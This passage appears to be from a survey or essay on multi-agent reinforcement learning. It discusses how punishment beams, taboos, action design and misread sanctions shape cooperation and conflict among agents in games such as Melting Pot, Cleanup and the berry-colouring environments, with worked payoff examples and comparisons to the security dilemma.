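A second experiment removes the difficulty of deciding who is guilty. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) put eight agents at a time in a field with berries of 24 colours. Each berry is worth 4 points, but one colour is poisonous. A hundred steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent starts getting only 1 point for each further berry. By then it has eaten many other berries, so it has little chance of working out which one caused the loss.

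In some groups, the poisonous berry is taboo. An agent that eats one changes colour in the eyes of the others, though it can't see its own mark. The mark disappears after a hit and determines what the hit is worth:

| Target | Shooter's score | Target's score | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

An agent always loses 20 points when it successfully fires at another agent. If the target is marked, the shooter receives the 35 points the target loses, for a net gain of 15.

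Only groups with a taboo learned to avoid the poison. Some groups had a second taboo, against a harmless berry, that the researchers call a "silly rule". Eating this berry produced the same mark and exposed an agent to the same punishment. These groups avoided poison better than groups with only the taboo against poison, and for a while they earned more in total.

The researchers compared 15 populations of each kind in ten successive stretches of training. The groups with the silly rule earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth stretches (p = 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022), and the differences in the fourth and fifth remained significant after correction for ten comparisons. The advantage in total reward did not last to the end of training. The group still loses 20 points when a marked agent is hit, and punishing an agent for eating a harmless berry does not prevent any poisoning.

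Köster and colleagues attribute the benefit to a difference between enforcing a rule and obeying it. An enforcer has to recognise a marked agent, chase it and aim, and it can use the same skills whichever berry caused the mark. To obey, an agent has to learn which berries to avoid. An agent that eats at random breaks a taboo with one berry in 24 when there is one taboo, and with one in 12 when there are two. The silly rule therefore gives novice enforcers about twice as many targets to practise on. As they improve, they punish offences sooner, so offenders can more easily connect the punishment to the offence. Later in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one, although twice as many were available.

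The researchers assigned the rules, so the experiment is good evidence that the extra taboo caused the improvement. The evidence that practice was the reason is less direct. Populations with one taboo that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (r = −0.79). The relationship was weaker in populations with two taboos and could have been due to chance (r = −0.39, p = 0.15).

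Tests of single agents support the same conclusion. The researchers put copies of each agent in an otherwise empty room with either one berry or one marked agent and timed their responses over 30 steps. Agents trained with the silly rule learned sooner to shoot the marked agent and avoid the poison.

In an earlier version of the study, Köster and colleagues report that some populations with one taboo learned to spare unmarked agents but later went back to shooting them, while no population with two taboos relapsed. For an action that can punish or harm at random, this stability may matter more than the temporary gain in reward, though the researchers did not establish what caused the stability. They also found that the silly rule tended to help more when the poison took longer to act or there were more kinds of berry to tell apart, although neither trend was steady.

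### Who pays the punisher?

The silly-rules experiment shows how agents learn to enforce a rule when two hard problems have already been solved for them. The environment determines who is guilty and rewards agents for punishing the guilty. Köster and colleagues acknowledge both points, calling the reward "hefty". They did not set out to show that punishment would arise without it.

The game also gives agents almost no other reason to shoot, because food is plentiful and a hit doesn't remove the target from the field. The agents therefore never have to choose between enforcing the rule and robbing a well-behaved neighbour of its food. If anything, robbery becomes a form of punishment, because anyone can take 35 points from a marked agent. The researchers compare this to medieval Iceland, where people could take a declared outlaw's property without repercussions.

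Trivedi, Chandak and colleagues varied the shooter's reward directly in *Altared Environments* (2024), using a berry game much like that of Vinitsky and colleagues. An agent that was hit lost 10 points in all three conditions. In the first, shooting did not change the shooter's score, and the agents failed to agree on a colour. In the second, a hidden rule favoured red, so a shooter gained 10 points for hitting an agent of any other colour and lost 10 for hitting a red one. In the third, the same rewards and penalties applied, but a patch in the middle of the map, the "altar", showed the approved colour to any agent that stepped on it.

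With either form of the rule, over 95% of the field was red halfway through an episode. The agents with the altar earned the most from berries after penalties for hits, and fewer of them free rode or planted other colours. So the reward determined whether the agents agreed on a colour, and public information about the rule seems to have improved their behaviour further. However, the designers chose red for these agents. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' experiment had to settle on a colour themselves, although they too received a bonus for hitting the right targets.

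Rewarding punishment can also make enforcers benefit from having offenders in the group. Correct hits kept rising over training in the groups with an altar. Trivedi and colleagues plausibly interpret this as continued vigilance against free riders, but each correct hit also earned the shooter as much reward as five to ten berries, and an agent can't earn that reward in a group where everyone obeys.

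### Missing and mistaken marks

Under the silly-rules payments, agents need accurate marks to judge when shooting is worthwhile. Suppose an agent must guess whether its target is guilty, and gains 15 points for shooting a guilty target but loses 20 for shooting an innocent one. Shooting is worthwhile only if the chance of guilt exceeds 20/35, or about 57%.

Now suppose every taboo berry produces a mark, but 10% of harmless berries do too. With one taboo colour in 24 and agents that eat at random, each berry has a 4.2% chance of causing a deserved mark and a 9.6% chance of causing a false one, so about 70% of marked agents would be innocent. If the reward depended on guilt, shooting a marked agent would lose about 9 points on average, and learners would presumably stop. If the reward depended on the mark, as it does in the real game, they would go on shooting, and most of their victims would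 be innocent.

A rate of false marks that does little damage at first can outweigh the true marks once agents mostly follow the norm. When agents eat at random, enforcement based on actual guilt stays worthwhile until about 3% of harmless berries cause false marks. Once agents comply well enough that only one in 100 berries they eat is taboo, that limit falls below 0.8%.

Agents may also learn to influence how they are marked. In an early version of the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues found that agents rapidly recoloured berries to avoid looking like free riders. They then made agents less likely to turn grey after eating when one colour already dominated the field. They added a similar allowance to the cleaning game, where an agent can eat 20 apples before it turns grey. The colours track free riding as well as they do partly because the designers adjusted the rules for when agents turn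 grey.

If targets showed no colours, the classifier would have little information about them except their positions. It might learn to classify any agent near a berry as disapproved, and the agents would be back to competing for food. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier needs a visible cue, and suggest giving it short video clips so that it can classify targets by what they did. Telling a careful harvester from a careless one in Harvest would probably require this kind of history.

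Public sanctions are hard to learn from even when they are always correct. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) placed a newcomer in a simulated community with an arbitrary hidden rule, such as which door to leave by. Any agent that broke the rule was immediately marked with a red cross that everyone could see. Agents trained from scratch on each rule finished their tasks without a violation in only 8% to 13% of tests. One agent design completed every task when violations and collisions carried no penalties, but rarely completed any when they did. These agents trained for a million steps, far fewer than the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study, so longer training might have helped.

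The best language model tested, Claude Opus 5, succeeded in 55% of tests. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 44% to 91% when the researchers told it the rule, so most of its difficulty was in working out the rule. The models learned mainly from their own violations and much less from watching other agents, so a public record is of little use to them. In the cleaning game, by contrast, Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did better with the full record than with only the shots they saw themselves, though the smaller sample was still enough to beat the baseline.

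### When the group enforces a bad norm

In Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments, some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant blue early on and shoot free riders, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as acceptable. An agent that then plants red counts as a violator, even though an all-red field would give half the group twice as many points per berry and leave the other half no worse off. The classifier predicts only whom the others will shoot and has no information about how a norm affects the group.

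A blue field is still worth more than twice as much as an even mixture in the calculation above, so a poor norm can be better than none. But Vinitsky and colleagues warn that in some games their agents might arrive only at harmful or deeply unfair norms. The classifier does not require a target's colour to reflect its conduct. If each agent had a fixed colour, an early run of shots at one colour could start the same bandwagon, and agents would then receive the internal reward for persecuting others of that colour.

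Freezing the classifiers makes a bad norm harder to undo. The agents can still change their behaviour, but what their classifiers predict the group will disapprove of stays the same. If blue berries later became worthless, an agent whose classifier had learned to classify planting red as disapproved would still earn a bonus for shooting agents that did it.

The berry game discourages reform even without shooting. As agents replant a blue field in red, the two colours slow each other's growth. At the halfway point, the formula gives 184 berries per 1,000 steps, worth about 230 points to the group, compared with 369 points before the change and 553 after it. The reformers would therefore lower everyone's rewards for a time, while other agents punished them with the same beam once used against free riders.

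## What changes when designers split, price or remove the action?

An agent trying to replant a blue field in red would have an easier time if its neighbours had no beam. The designers of these games could remove the beam, penalise each shot, weaken the effect of a hit, or provide separate actions for helping and harming. Each choice affects how often agents attack one another, and some also affect how easily agents learn to help.

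### One command with several effects

*Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) introduces a survival game called Craftax-Coop. (A different environment, also named Multi-Agent Craftax, appears in *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (2025).) Three agents with different skills explore a dungeon, gather food and fight monsters, and all three receive every reward. An agent revives a fallen teammate by approaching it and using DO, a general-purpose command. The teammate keeps its belongings and returns with one health point. Because the agents share their rewards, they have no selfish reason to attack one another, but they can still do so by accident. The paper mentions this friendly fire but doesn't say which command causes it.

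A general-purpose command makes a rare helpful use easier to discover. The original Craftax has 53 actions, so an agent choosing among them at random would take 53 steps on average to try a separate "revive" command. An agent that already used the general-purpose DO command for other work on 30% of its steps would revive a teammate in front of it after about three steps.

Learning also carries over from one use to another. Suppose the last layer of an agent's network estimates the value of DO as w·φ(s) + b, where φ(s) is a list of features of situation s, and w and b are numbers that the agent learns. After a surprise of size δ in situation s, a learning step with rate α changes the estimate in another situation s′ by

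ΔQ(s′, DO) = αδ[φ(s)·φ(s′) + 1]

The product φ(s)·φ(s′) measures how similarly the network represents the two situations. If the product is 1 for the updated situation with itself and 0.5 for that situation with the other, the other situation's estimate moves three-quarters as far. An agent rewarded for DO in front of a rock will therefore also try it more in front of a teammate. With separate commands, each would have its own w and b, so this direct carry-over would disappear.

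The same carry-over can cause accidents. Suppose DO also injured any living teammate in front of the agent. If the agent used DO on 30% of steps and had a teammate in front of it on 1% of steps, it would cause about 30 injuries in 10,000 steps. If only a separate attack command could hurt teammates, and the agent chose it at random on 1% of steps, it would cause about one injury. The agent could learn not to use DO when a teammate is in front of it, but only if the injuries lowered its own reward and it could trace the loss to its own action.

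Al Omari and colleagues found that agents in a related game earned less as their number grew, and that the decline was smaller when each agent received only its own rewards. They attribute this partly to the difficulty of working out which agent earned a shared reward. Their experiments vary the rewards, the learning algorithm and the number of agents, but not the command, so they don't show whether the combined command helps or hurts.

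Giving a helpful act its own command doesn't guarantee that agents will learn it. Craftax-Coop has separate commands for trading. One agent requests a resource, and another has ten steps to hand it over. Only the Warrior can make a stone sword, and it needs stone from the Miner. With one of the three learning algorithms, the Warrior never made the sword.

Combined commands can also have unplanned effects. In older versions of a simpler, single-player edition of Craftax, a bug meant that DO could revive dead creatures, according to the Craftax page on PyPI, a repository of Python software.

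### Beams that paint, and beams that settle accounts

In Melting Pot's paintball games, two teams use a single beam to colour the ground, hit opponents, and free players stuck on squares that the other team has painted. Players standing on their own colour recover up to 3 health points, while those on the opponents' colour drop to 1. Painting a corridor therefore helps teammates and weakens opponents who pass through it. The designers prevented accidental harm by making teammates immune to the beam.

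The paintball games suggest that giving one command several effects isn't what makes learning hard. *Melting Pot 2.0* reports that agents could start learning to hold a central hill with the ordinary rewards. In the flag game, which uses the same beam, agents acting at random rarely captured a flag, and the designers gave their own bots extra points for intermediate steps, including 1 point for hitting an opponent. The flag game was probably hard to learn because the final reward was rare. In a variant of the hill game, the designers rewarded bots for shooting while they controlled the hill instead of for holding it. Those bots learned to wait in the opponents' base and shoot players as they reappeared.

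The "in the Matrix" games of Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues use a different combined beam. Players walk around collecting tokens, for example green for "cooperate" and red for "defect". When one player hits another with the beam, both receive rewards that depend on the tokens they carry. If v and u are the proportions of each colour that the two players hold, and A is the payoff table, the shooter receives vᵀAu.

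In the Prisoner's Dilemma version, the payoffs are 3, 0, 4 and 1. If a player with three green tokens and one red meets a player with two of each, the first gets 1.75 points and the second gets 2.75. The lower scorer then loses its tokens and leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, even if it fired the shot.

The shooter has an advantage even when both players score the same. If both carry only green tokens, each receives 3 points, but the target drops out for 200 steps while the shooter keeps its tokens and can look for another partner. Two committed cooperators therefore each have a reason to fire first. The shot is weak evidence of whether a player is cooperating, because each player made that choice earlier, when collecting tokens, and players can't see what others carry.

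### Separate commands can still be dual-use

Like Cleanup, Melting Pot's territory games have separate beams for productive work and for attack. One claims resources, and another removes players and destroys resources. A claimed resource starts to yield reward after 100 steps, averaging 0.01 points per step, so a claim made at the start of an episode is worth about 9 points.

Players can still use the claiming beam aggressively. It reaches two squares, so a player beside a wall two resources thick can claim both the near resource and the one on its neighbour's side. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that the neighbour might reasonably see this as somewhat aggressive, though less so than a shot from the other beam. Splitting the commands separated claiming from destruction, but players can still use the same claiming command to mark out their own land or take someone else's.

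A beam that only mines can still harm other players. In a mining game in *Melting Pot 2.0*, exactly two players must hit a piece of gold within three steps, and each then gets 8 points. If a third joins in, the gold reverts to its original state and nobody gets anything. A player trying to mine can therefore deprive two others of 8 points each, using the same action that would have earned it 8 points with only one partner.

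In another game in the collection, the beam comes closer to an action that can only help. It takes one token from the shooter and gives the target up to three. Selfish players can still defect by accepting tokens from generous players and not firing in return.

### Taking the beam away

*Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (Köster, McKee and colleagues, 2020) provides the clearest test of removing the beam from a game about joint work. It uses a larger version of the berry game, called Allelopathic Harvest, with 24 agents, 685 berry plants and five colours to choose from. In the main long runs, 11 agents preferred red, and groups of five, four and four each preferred another colour.

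A hit removed its target for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode, and the shooter then had to wait 200 steps before firing again. Agents planted with separate beams, so they could still replant the field when the weapon was disabled. Unlike Vinitsky and colleagues' agents, these agents received no internal reward for hitting the right targets.

Groups settled on one colour more thoroughly when the researchers disabled the weapon. The measure was entropy, which is high when the colours are evenly mixed and zero when only one is left:

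H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

Here pₖ is the share of plants with colour k. Some example fields show the scale:

| Field | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|
| Five equal colours | 2.32 |
| One colour at 58%, the rest equal | 1.82 |
| One colour at 80%, the rest equal | 1.12 |
| Two colours at 50% each | 1.00 |
| One colour only | 0 |

Köster and colleagues plot average entropy over several runs but give no values in the text, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to how well a group does. The field with two equal colours has lower entropy than the one with 80% of a single colour but would produce fewer berries.

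Agents could still reach agreement with the beam enabled. In one long run, the field gradually turned red as agents that preferred blue, and later those that preferred yellow, began planting red. The beam didn't always lead to shooting, either. When the researchers started four equal groups in an all-yellow field, the agents didn't shoot one another or replant anything, and they ate as many berries as the game allowed. Three of the four groups would have preferred another colour, but they would have gained little by fighting over it.

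When Köster and colleagues used walls to divide the field into quadrants that agents could enter only from the middle, the agents shot one another more. Walls make shots harder to evade and force neighbours to compete for the same berries. The researchers mention additional runs for the default game and the game without a weapon, but not for the walled version, so this result may come from a single run.

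### Why removal helps in one game and hurts in another

Perolat and colleagues found the reverse in the commons game, where agents without a beam used the apples less sustainably. The results differ partly because the effect of removing an agent from the map depends on what it would have done there. Removal helps an orchard close to collapse by preventing the agent from overharvesting. But if the group depends on everyone's work, it suffers because the missing agent can't plant or clean.

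When agents do different things, the effect of the beam depends heavily on whom it hits, as an example with invented numbers shows. In a group of five, three idlers each eat 0.2 apples per step that others would have eaten, and two cleaners each make 0.5 apples per step available to the rest. If an idler is sent away for 25 steps, the others gain 5 apples. If a cleaner is sent away for as long, they lose 12.5. If agents fire at random, the others lose an average of 2 apples per hit. The beam helps only when more than 71% of hits land on idlers.

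In an overcrowded orchard where everyone harvests in the same way, even random shots help, so agents don't need to recognise offenders for a beam to protect the orchard. But in a game where agents must work together, badly aimed shots can do more harm than good.

*Melting Pot 2.0* describes a similar trade-off for predators that hunt other players. Eating another predator earns no reward, but it removes a competitor for prey, which can help the predator in an open field. Where prey must escape through a narrow passage, eating another predator can hurt the one that does it, because fewer predators are left to guard the way out.

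Lost labour probably explains only part of the berry result. Suppose all 24 agents agree on a colour and each plants one berry every 20 steps. Raising that colour from a fifth of the field to 80% would take about 340 steps. With a quarter of the agents off the map, it would take about 460, a small delay in an episode of 8,000 steps. The beam may do more damage by letting small groups defend patches of their own colour. It may also make planting less worthwhile, because an agent in a time-out can't eat the berries it planted.

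The beam is also much stronger in the berry game. A time-out lasts 2.5% of the episode in both games (200 of 8,000 steps in the berry game and 25 of 1,000 in the other), but the longer one does far more damage to an agent that discounts later rewards. With steady income and a discount factor of 0.99, an agent loses 22% of the value of its future rewards in a 25-step time-out and 87% in a 200-step one. Being able to inflict a hit is therefore worth more to a rival in the berry game.

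The studies also measured different outcomes. Perolat and colleagues recorded when agents ate their apples, and Köster and colleagues recorded the mix of colours. A cleaner comparison would run both games with and without the same beam and count the food eaten. The argument about harvesters and workers fits both results well, but neither experiment tests it on its own.

Norm-guided shooting complicates the case for removing the beam. Vinitsky and colleagues' norm-learning agents outperformed the baseline agents, but both groups had the beam, so the experiment doesn't show whether norm-guided shooting works better than having no beam.

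Outside the beam games, removing punishment can sharply reduce cooperation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) tested a model trained on collective reward in a public goods game. With a punishment stage, the model contributed 94% to 97% of its money throughout training. Without one, contributions peaked at 81%, fell to 31% and ended at 50% to 53%. Contributions with punishment showed no trend, so the model doesn't seem to have learned them gradually over the training measured. The contribution rate excludes what players lose to punishment.

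### What a hit costs, and what it does

Designers who keep the beam still have many details to set. The table compares the main versions.

| Game | Limit or cost for the shooter | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Commons, 2017 | No points lost | Out for 25 steps |
| Cleanup, 2018 | 1 point per hit | Loses 50 points and stays in play |
| Cleanup, Melting Pot | No points lost | Out for 50 steps |
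| Berry game, 2020 | 200-step wait between shots | Out for 200 steps |
| Berry game, Melting Pot | 4-step wait between shots | Frozen for 25 steps; a second hit within 50 steps costs 10 points and another 25 steps |
| Territory, Melting Pot | No points lost | Out for the rest of the episode, with all claims cancelled |
| "In the Matrix", Melting Pot | Removal if the shooter scores less | Removal if the target scores less or ties |

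A fixed penalty for every shot, meant to discourage abuse, can deter punishment before it deters theft. Suppose a robbery gains the shooter 4 apples, while punishing a free rider yields 10 extra apples that five agents share equally, so the punisher gets only 2.

| Charge | Robber's net gain | Punisher's net gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | −1 | −3 |

At any charge between 2 and 4 points, robbery is still profitable and punishment isn't, because the robber keeps everything it gains while the punisher shares the benefit with the group. A flat charge would deter robbery before punishment only if the punisher's own share were larger than the robber's gain. Charges that depend on the target, as in *Altared Environments*, avoid this problem, but someone then has to decide which targets deserve to be hit.

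A large enough penalty can stop agents from shooting without resolving the underlying dilemma. To create peaceful opponents for tests in the orchard, *Melting Pot 2.0* trained some bots with a penalty for each use of the beam. The bots learned never to fire but still harvested unsustainably, as other selfish agents did there. These bots were made as test partners, so this isn't a controlled experiment on penalties.

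*Emergence of cooperation under punishment* (2024) varies how much payoff an agent loses by punishing, in a controlled way, but uses a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma without beams or food. When punishers lost little, cooperation rose gradually as the punishment became more severe. When they lost a lot, agents kept defecting until the severity passed a threshold, and then almost all of them switched to cooperation.

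The level of cooperation also depended on whether the researchers were raising or lowering the cost, an effect known as hysteresis. A designer who raised the cost until cooperation collapsed might therefore have to cut it well below that point to restore cooperation. The cost in this model falls on cooperators, and the agents can't use punishment to steal food, so the model doesn't show how a cost on shooting would divide shots between enforcement and robbery.

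### Time-outs, fines and freezes

Changing what the action does to the target can discourage robbery more selectively than penalizing the shooter. A fine on the target is less useful to a robber than a time-out, but it may serve a punisher just as well, because a punisher mainly wants the target to behave differently later.

This argument is based on the games' rules, and it is hard to find a controlled comparison that supports it. Perolat and colleagues used time-outs and Hughes and colleagues used fines, but their studies also differ in how agents were rewarded. The evidence on the severity of hits is better. Agents attacked less when hits were less severe, both in Gathering and in the evolving populations of Bejjani and colleagues.

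The two-stage penalty in Melting Pot's berry game may be less mild than it looks, because the first hit may not work as a warning. That hit freezes the target for 25 steps, and the shooter can fire again after about five, so a persistent shooter can impose the full penalty before the target has any chance to change its behaviour. A rule protecting frozen agents from further hits would fix this.

When a shot removes its target for the rest of the episode, as in the territory games, it can't serve as a warning either. The target can learn to behave differently in later episodes, but in the current one the shot only removes it and frees its land.

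Where a player returns after a hit also matters. In the Melting Pot orchard that takes two agents to defend, a player removed by a hit always reappears outside the room and must get past the guards to re-enter. The hit therefore evicts the player, which can set the player back far more than the time-out itself.

### Reloading, range and witnesses

The waiting time between shots limits how many rivals one agent can keep out of play. In the 2020 berry game, the wait and the time-out after a hit both lasted 200 steps, so an agent could keep only one other agent off the map at a time. With Melting Pot's settings, a shooter with perfect aim could keep about five agents frozen at once.

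A long wait between shots also gives agents less practice at firing. An agent that chose at random among the 12 actions of the 2020 game would fire about 670 times in an episode if it never had to wait, but only about 38 times with a 200-step wait. Agents therefore learn both theft and enforcement more slowly. The wait also gives a trained agent a reason to save its shot, because it can't defend itself while it waits.

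A longer beam probably helps both theft and defence, because an attacker spends less time getting into position and a guard can cover an entrance from further away. The range of a helpful beam can determine whether there is a dilemma. If the cleaning beam in Cleanup reached the river from the orchard, agents would lose much less harvesting time by cleaning. As with fines and time-outs, experiments that change only the range or only the waiting time are hard to find.

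Designers can also make the consequences of a shot depend on who sees it. In Hidden Agenda, a Melting Pot game of secret roles, one impostor can shoot any of four crewmates, freezing them for the rest of the episode. If another player sees the shot, all the players move to a room to vote, and a majority can expel one of them. The crewmates can't shoot, so they can remove a player only by agreeing on a target. The vote is also a dual-use action, because it can expel either the impostor or an innocent crewmate.

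## Does mistaking punishment for attack spread conflict?

In Hidden Agenda, a witness to a shot knows that the shooter is the impostor, because no other player can fire. But in Cleanup and Harvest, every agent can fire the beam. A witness sees who fired and at whom, but not why, and the target often knows no more than the witness. If agents respond to punishment as they would to robbery, a shot that enforces a rule could start a fight. Showing that hits are ambiguous is much easier than showing that the ambiguity makes learning agents fight.

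### What a single hit reveals

In an example with invented numbers, half the agents in a group are enforcers and half are raiders. Enforcers hit free riders in half of their encounters and never hit anyone else. Raiders hit in 30% of their encounters, regardless of the target. One in five potential targets is a free rider.

An enforcer therefore fires in 0.2 × 0.5 = 10% of its encounters and a raider in 30%. Out of every 40 hits, 10 come from enforcers, so a witness that knows nothing about the victim should put the chance that the shooter is an enforcer at 25%. If the victim was a free rider, the comparison is between 50% and 30%, and the chance rises to 50/80, or 62.5%. More observations change the odds further:

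| What the witness has seen an agent do | Chance that it is an enforcer |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| Hit an unknown target | 25% |
| Hit a free rider | 62.5% |
| Hit two free riders | 74% |
| Hit a free rider and leave five workers alone | 91% |
| Hit a worker | 0% |

Seeing an agent hold its fire is nearly as informative as seeing it shoot. An enforcer always leaves a worker alone, while a raider does so 70% of the time, so a few peaceful encounters with workers help a lot in distinguishing the two.

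Successful enforcement also makes a hit look more like aggression, because enforcers have fewer free riders to punish. If only 5% of targets are free riders, enforcers fire in 2.5% of encounters while raiders still fire in 30%, so a hit on an unknown target comes from an enforcer only about 8% of the time.

The 0% in the last row depends on everyone agreeing about who is a free rider. Suppose that, of the agents the witness considers workers, enforcers consider one in ten to be free riders. Enforcers then hit 5% of the agents the witness considers workers, and when one of these agents is hit, there is a 14% chance that the shooter is an enforcer. A witness that didn't allow for this disagreement would be certain that the shooter was a raider, and would sometimes be wrong.

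Raiders also weaken the incentive to work. In the original group, a free rider that starts working cuts its chance of being hit from 40% to 15% per encounter. If nine in ten agents are raiders, the chance falls only from 32% to 27%.

### The security dilemma

International relations scholars call a similar problem the security dilemma. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes how a state that tries to make itself safer often makes others less safe, whether it means to or not. Window bars protect a house without endangering anyone else, but a navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping could also raid another country's coast and cut off its colonies. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* summarises the argument as showing that even states with compatible goals can end up in competition and at war.

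How bad the dilemma gets depends on whether attack is easier than defence, and on whether the means of defence can also serve for attack. Together these give what *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* calls four possible security worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The same weapons serve both | Peaceful states have reason to strike first, and nobody can identify them as peaceful | States still alarm one another, but can protect themselves |
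| The weapons differ | Aggression can pay, but others see the preparations | The safest case |

An agent can fire the same beam while guarding an orchard or raiding one, so the beam alone doesn't show whether the agent is defending or attacking. Politicians at the disarmament talks between the world wars argued about whether any weapon could be classed as offensive or defensive. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga said that the answer depends on "which end of it you are looking at".

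Jervis thinks some defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. A fort comes close to being purely defensive, because it can keep others out of your territory but can't enter theirs. Even so, a fort can help an aggressor by protecting one border while the aggressor's army crosses another. Before the United States entered the First World War, Woodrow Wilson wanted to arm merchant ships only with guns at the stern, so that they couldn't start a fight. A grid-world equivalent would be a beam that fires only backwards, or one that works only inside the agent's own room. The usual beam has neither limit, since it fires wherever the agent faces and the agent can walk almost anywhere.

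Jervis's point about vulnerability is the part of his argument that best applies to multi-agent reinforcement learning. He holds that fear of exploitation drives the security dilemma most strongly. A state can wait to see what a neighbour does if it can survive a surprise attack. Otherwise, it has to react to the first ambiguous sign.

The same holds for a reward-seeking agent. Suppose a neighbour approaches and will shoot with probability p, which would cost the agent L points, and that firing first prevents this at a cost of half a point. Firing first pays if pL is greater than 0.5. In the 2017 commons game, an agent that eats 0.1 apples a step loses 2.5 points in a 25-step time-out, so firing first pays if p is above 20%. In Melting Pot's territory games, where removal lasts for the rest of the episode, an agent with 20 active resources and 800 steps left would lose about 160 points, so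 firing first pays even if the neighbour would shoot only once in 300 approaches. (This ignores whatever else the agent gains by removing a neighbour, such as its food or land.)

The analogy weakens here because that calculation doesn't include why the neighbour might shoot. Jervis writes about leaders who form beliefs about other countries' intentions and can get them wrong, whereas independent learners hold no explicit beliefs about intent. A Q-learner estimates how much reward follows when it holds its fire near an approaching agent, averaging over enforcers and raiders that look alike. The learner may shoot first even when this estimate is accurate.

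For a reinforcement learning agent, "mistaking punishment for attack" means only that it responds the same way to both when different responses would earn it more reward. This can happen because the two look the same in its observations, or because its network hasn't learned to tell them apart. Agents have one advantage over countries, which is that they can be shot in thousands of episodes and so have many chances to find any visible cue that separates punishment from robbery.

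Even a good cue to an agent's motives can fail when shooting brings no benefit. Montgomery (2006) argues in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that when defence has the advantage, all states tend to adopt defensive forces, so peaceful states have to make large concessions to show their motives. He concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only when attack and defence differ and neither has the advantage. In the beam games, even raiders would leave others alone while apples are plentiful, so an agent's restraint then gives little evidence of what it will do when apples run out.

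### Learning beside aggressors

The closest thing to evidence that aggression spreads among learning agents comes from Territory: Rooms, a Melting Pot game. Nine players start in separate rooms whose walls are made of resources that players can claim for reward. Two hits from the zapping beam permanently destroy a resource, leaving a gap in the wall.

The layout makes a peaceful division obvious, as each player can claim the walls of its own room and stay there. This peace could collapse without any player misunderstanding another, through a chain of invasions that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe. A player that breaks into the next room leaves its own undefended, which gives a neighbour reason to invade it and leave another room empty.

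The game's test bots became aggressive alongside training partners that were rewarded for attacking, even though the test bots got no such reward and still focused mainly on claiming resources.

The researchers then tested agents that had trained without these bots. Scores are average points per tested agent. A resource claimed at the start of an episode yields about 9 points, so 236 points corresponds to roughly 26 such resources.

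| Tested agents | With their own group | Eight of them with one aggressive bot | One of them among eight aggressive bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C, own reward | 236 | 186 | 27 |
| OPRE, own reward | 220 | 158 | 6 |
| V-MPO, own reward | 54 | 128 | 6 |
| A3C, shared reward | 199 | 160 | 13 |
| OPRE, shared reward | 112 | 71 | 15 |
| V-MPO, shared reward | 233 | 162 | 4 |
| Agent trained for that test | – | 204 | 273 |
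| Random actions | 10 | 9 | 2 |

The tested agents were trained with three learning algorithms, A3C, OPRE and V-MPO. In five of the six groups, one aggressive bot lowered the average score by 20% to 37%. The exception, V-MPO with its own reward, scored higher with the bot than without it, for no obvious reason. The tested agents had stopped learning, so the losses don't show aggression spreading during the test. They may come entirely from the bot's shots and the land it took.

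An agent that trained among eight aggressive bots learned to earn 273 points (last column), more than the average member of any of the peaceful groups. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues suggest that the best strategy is often to wait for a battle and then claim the land of players that have gone. Fighting therefore rewards further invasions by leaving land open.

That may also be how the bots became aggressive. They could have learned to defend themselves, to shoot before a neighbour did, or to move into empty land, all sensible responses to partners that really were attackers. The experiment had no punishers for the bots to mistake for attackers, so it can't show that this mistake spreads conflict. The paper also doesn't give firing rates or compare the bots with similar ones trained with peaceful partners.

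A direct test would train one group of newcomers beside armed partners that shoot only intruders, and another beside partners that shoot anyone but hit equally often. Researchers could hide or show the intrusions and measure whether the first group became more aggressive when they couldn't see what the victims had done.

Territory: Open, which has the same rules but no rooms, would suit such a test. One of its bots runs around claiming as much land as it can but seldom fires. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues write that the right response is often to shoot it early, so that the other players can divide the resources fairly. To a player that saw only the shot, this would look like an unprovoked attack. With this bot present, the average scores of agents trained on their own reward fell by 27% to 35%.

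### Retaliation against the wrong agent

Retaliation can spread a conflict even when the retaliating agent has correctly recognised an attack. In Melting Pot's Prisoner's Dilemma, where players use a beam to trigger payoffs, some of the bots are "grim reciprocators". They cooperate until partners have defected on them a set number of times, then try to defect on everyone they meet. Each player has its own colour, so the bots could in principle retaliate only against players who had defected on them, but they are scripted to ignore who did.

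Mistaking punishment for attack produces what Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues call a "wave of recrimination". If one defection is enough to make a bot start defecting, and each bot that starts then defects on two others that have not, a single defection spreads to all seven bots in three rounds (1 + 2 + 4).

The researchers put single agents trained on their own reward into groups of these bots. The agents scored 33 to 52 points when the bots began retaliating after two defections, and 24 to 33 when they began after one. Even the lower scores were well above the 7 or so points that such agents earned among themselves. This is probably because each agent was only one of several partners a bot could meet, so the bots inflicted much of the retaliation on one another. The designers wrote the rule that produced the wave of retaliation, so the wave is not a finding about learning.

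Agents may also retaliate against someone who has done nothing wrong. Some Cleanup bots in the same collection alternate between eating and cleaning every 250 steps. One version cleans first and the other eats first. An agent that gives up on anyone it sees idling would give up on the bots that eat first, although they clean as much as the others.

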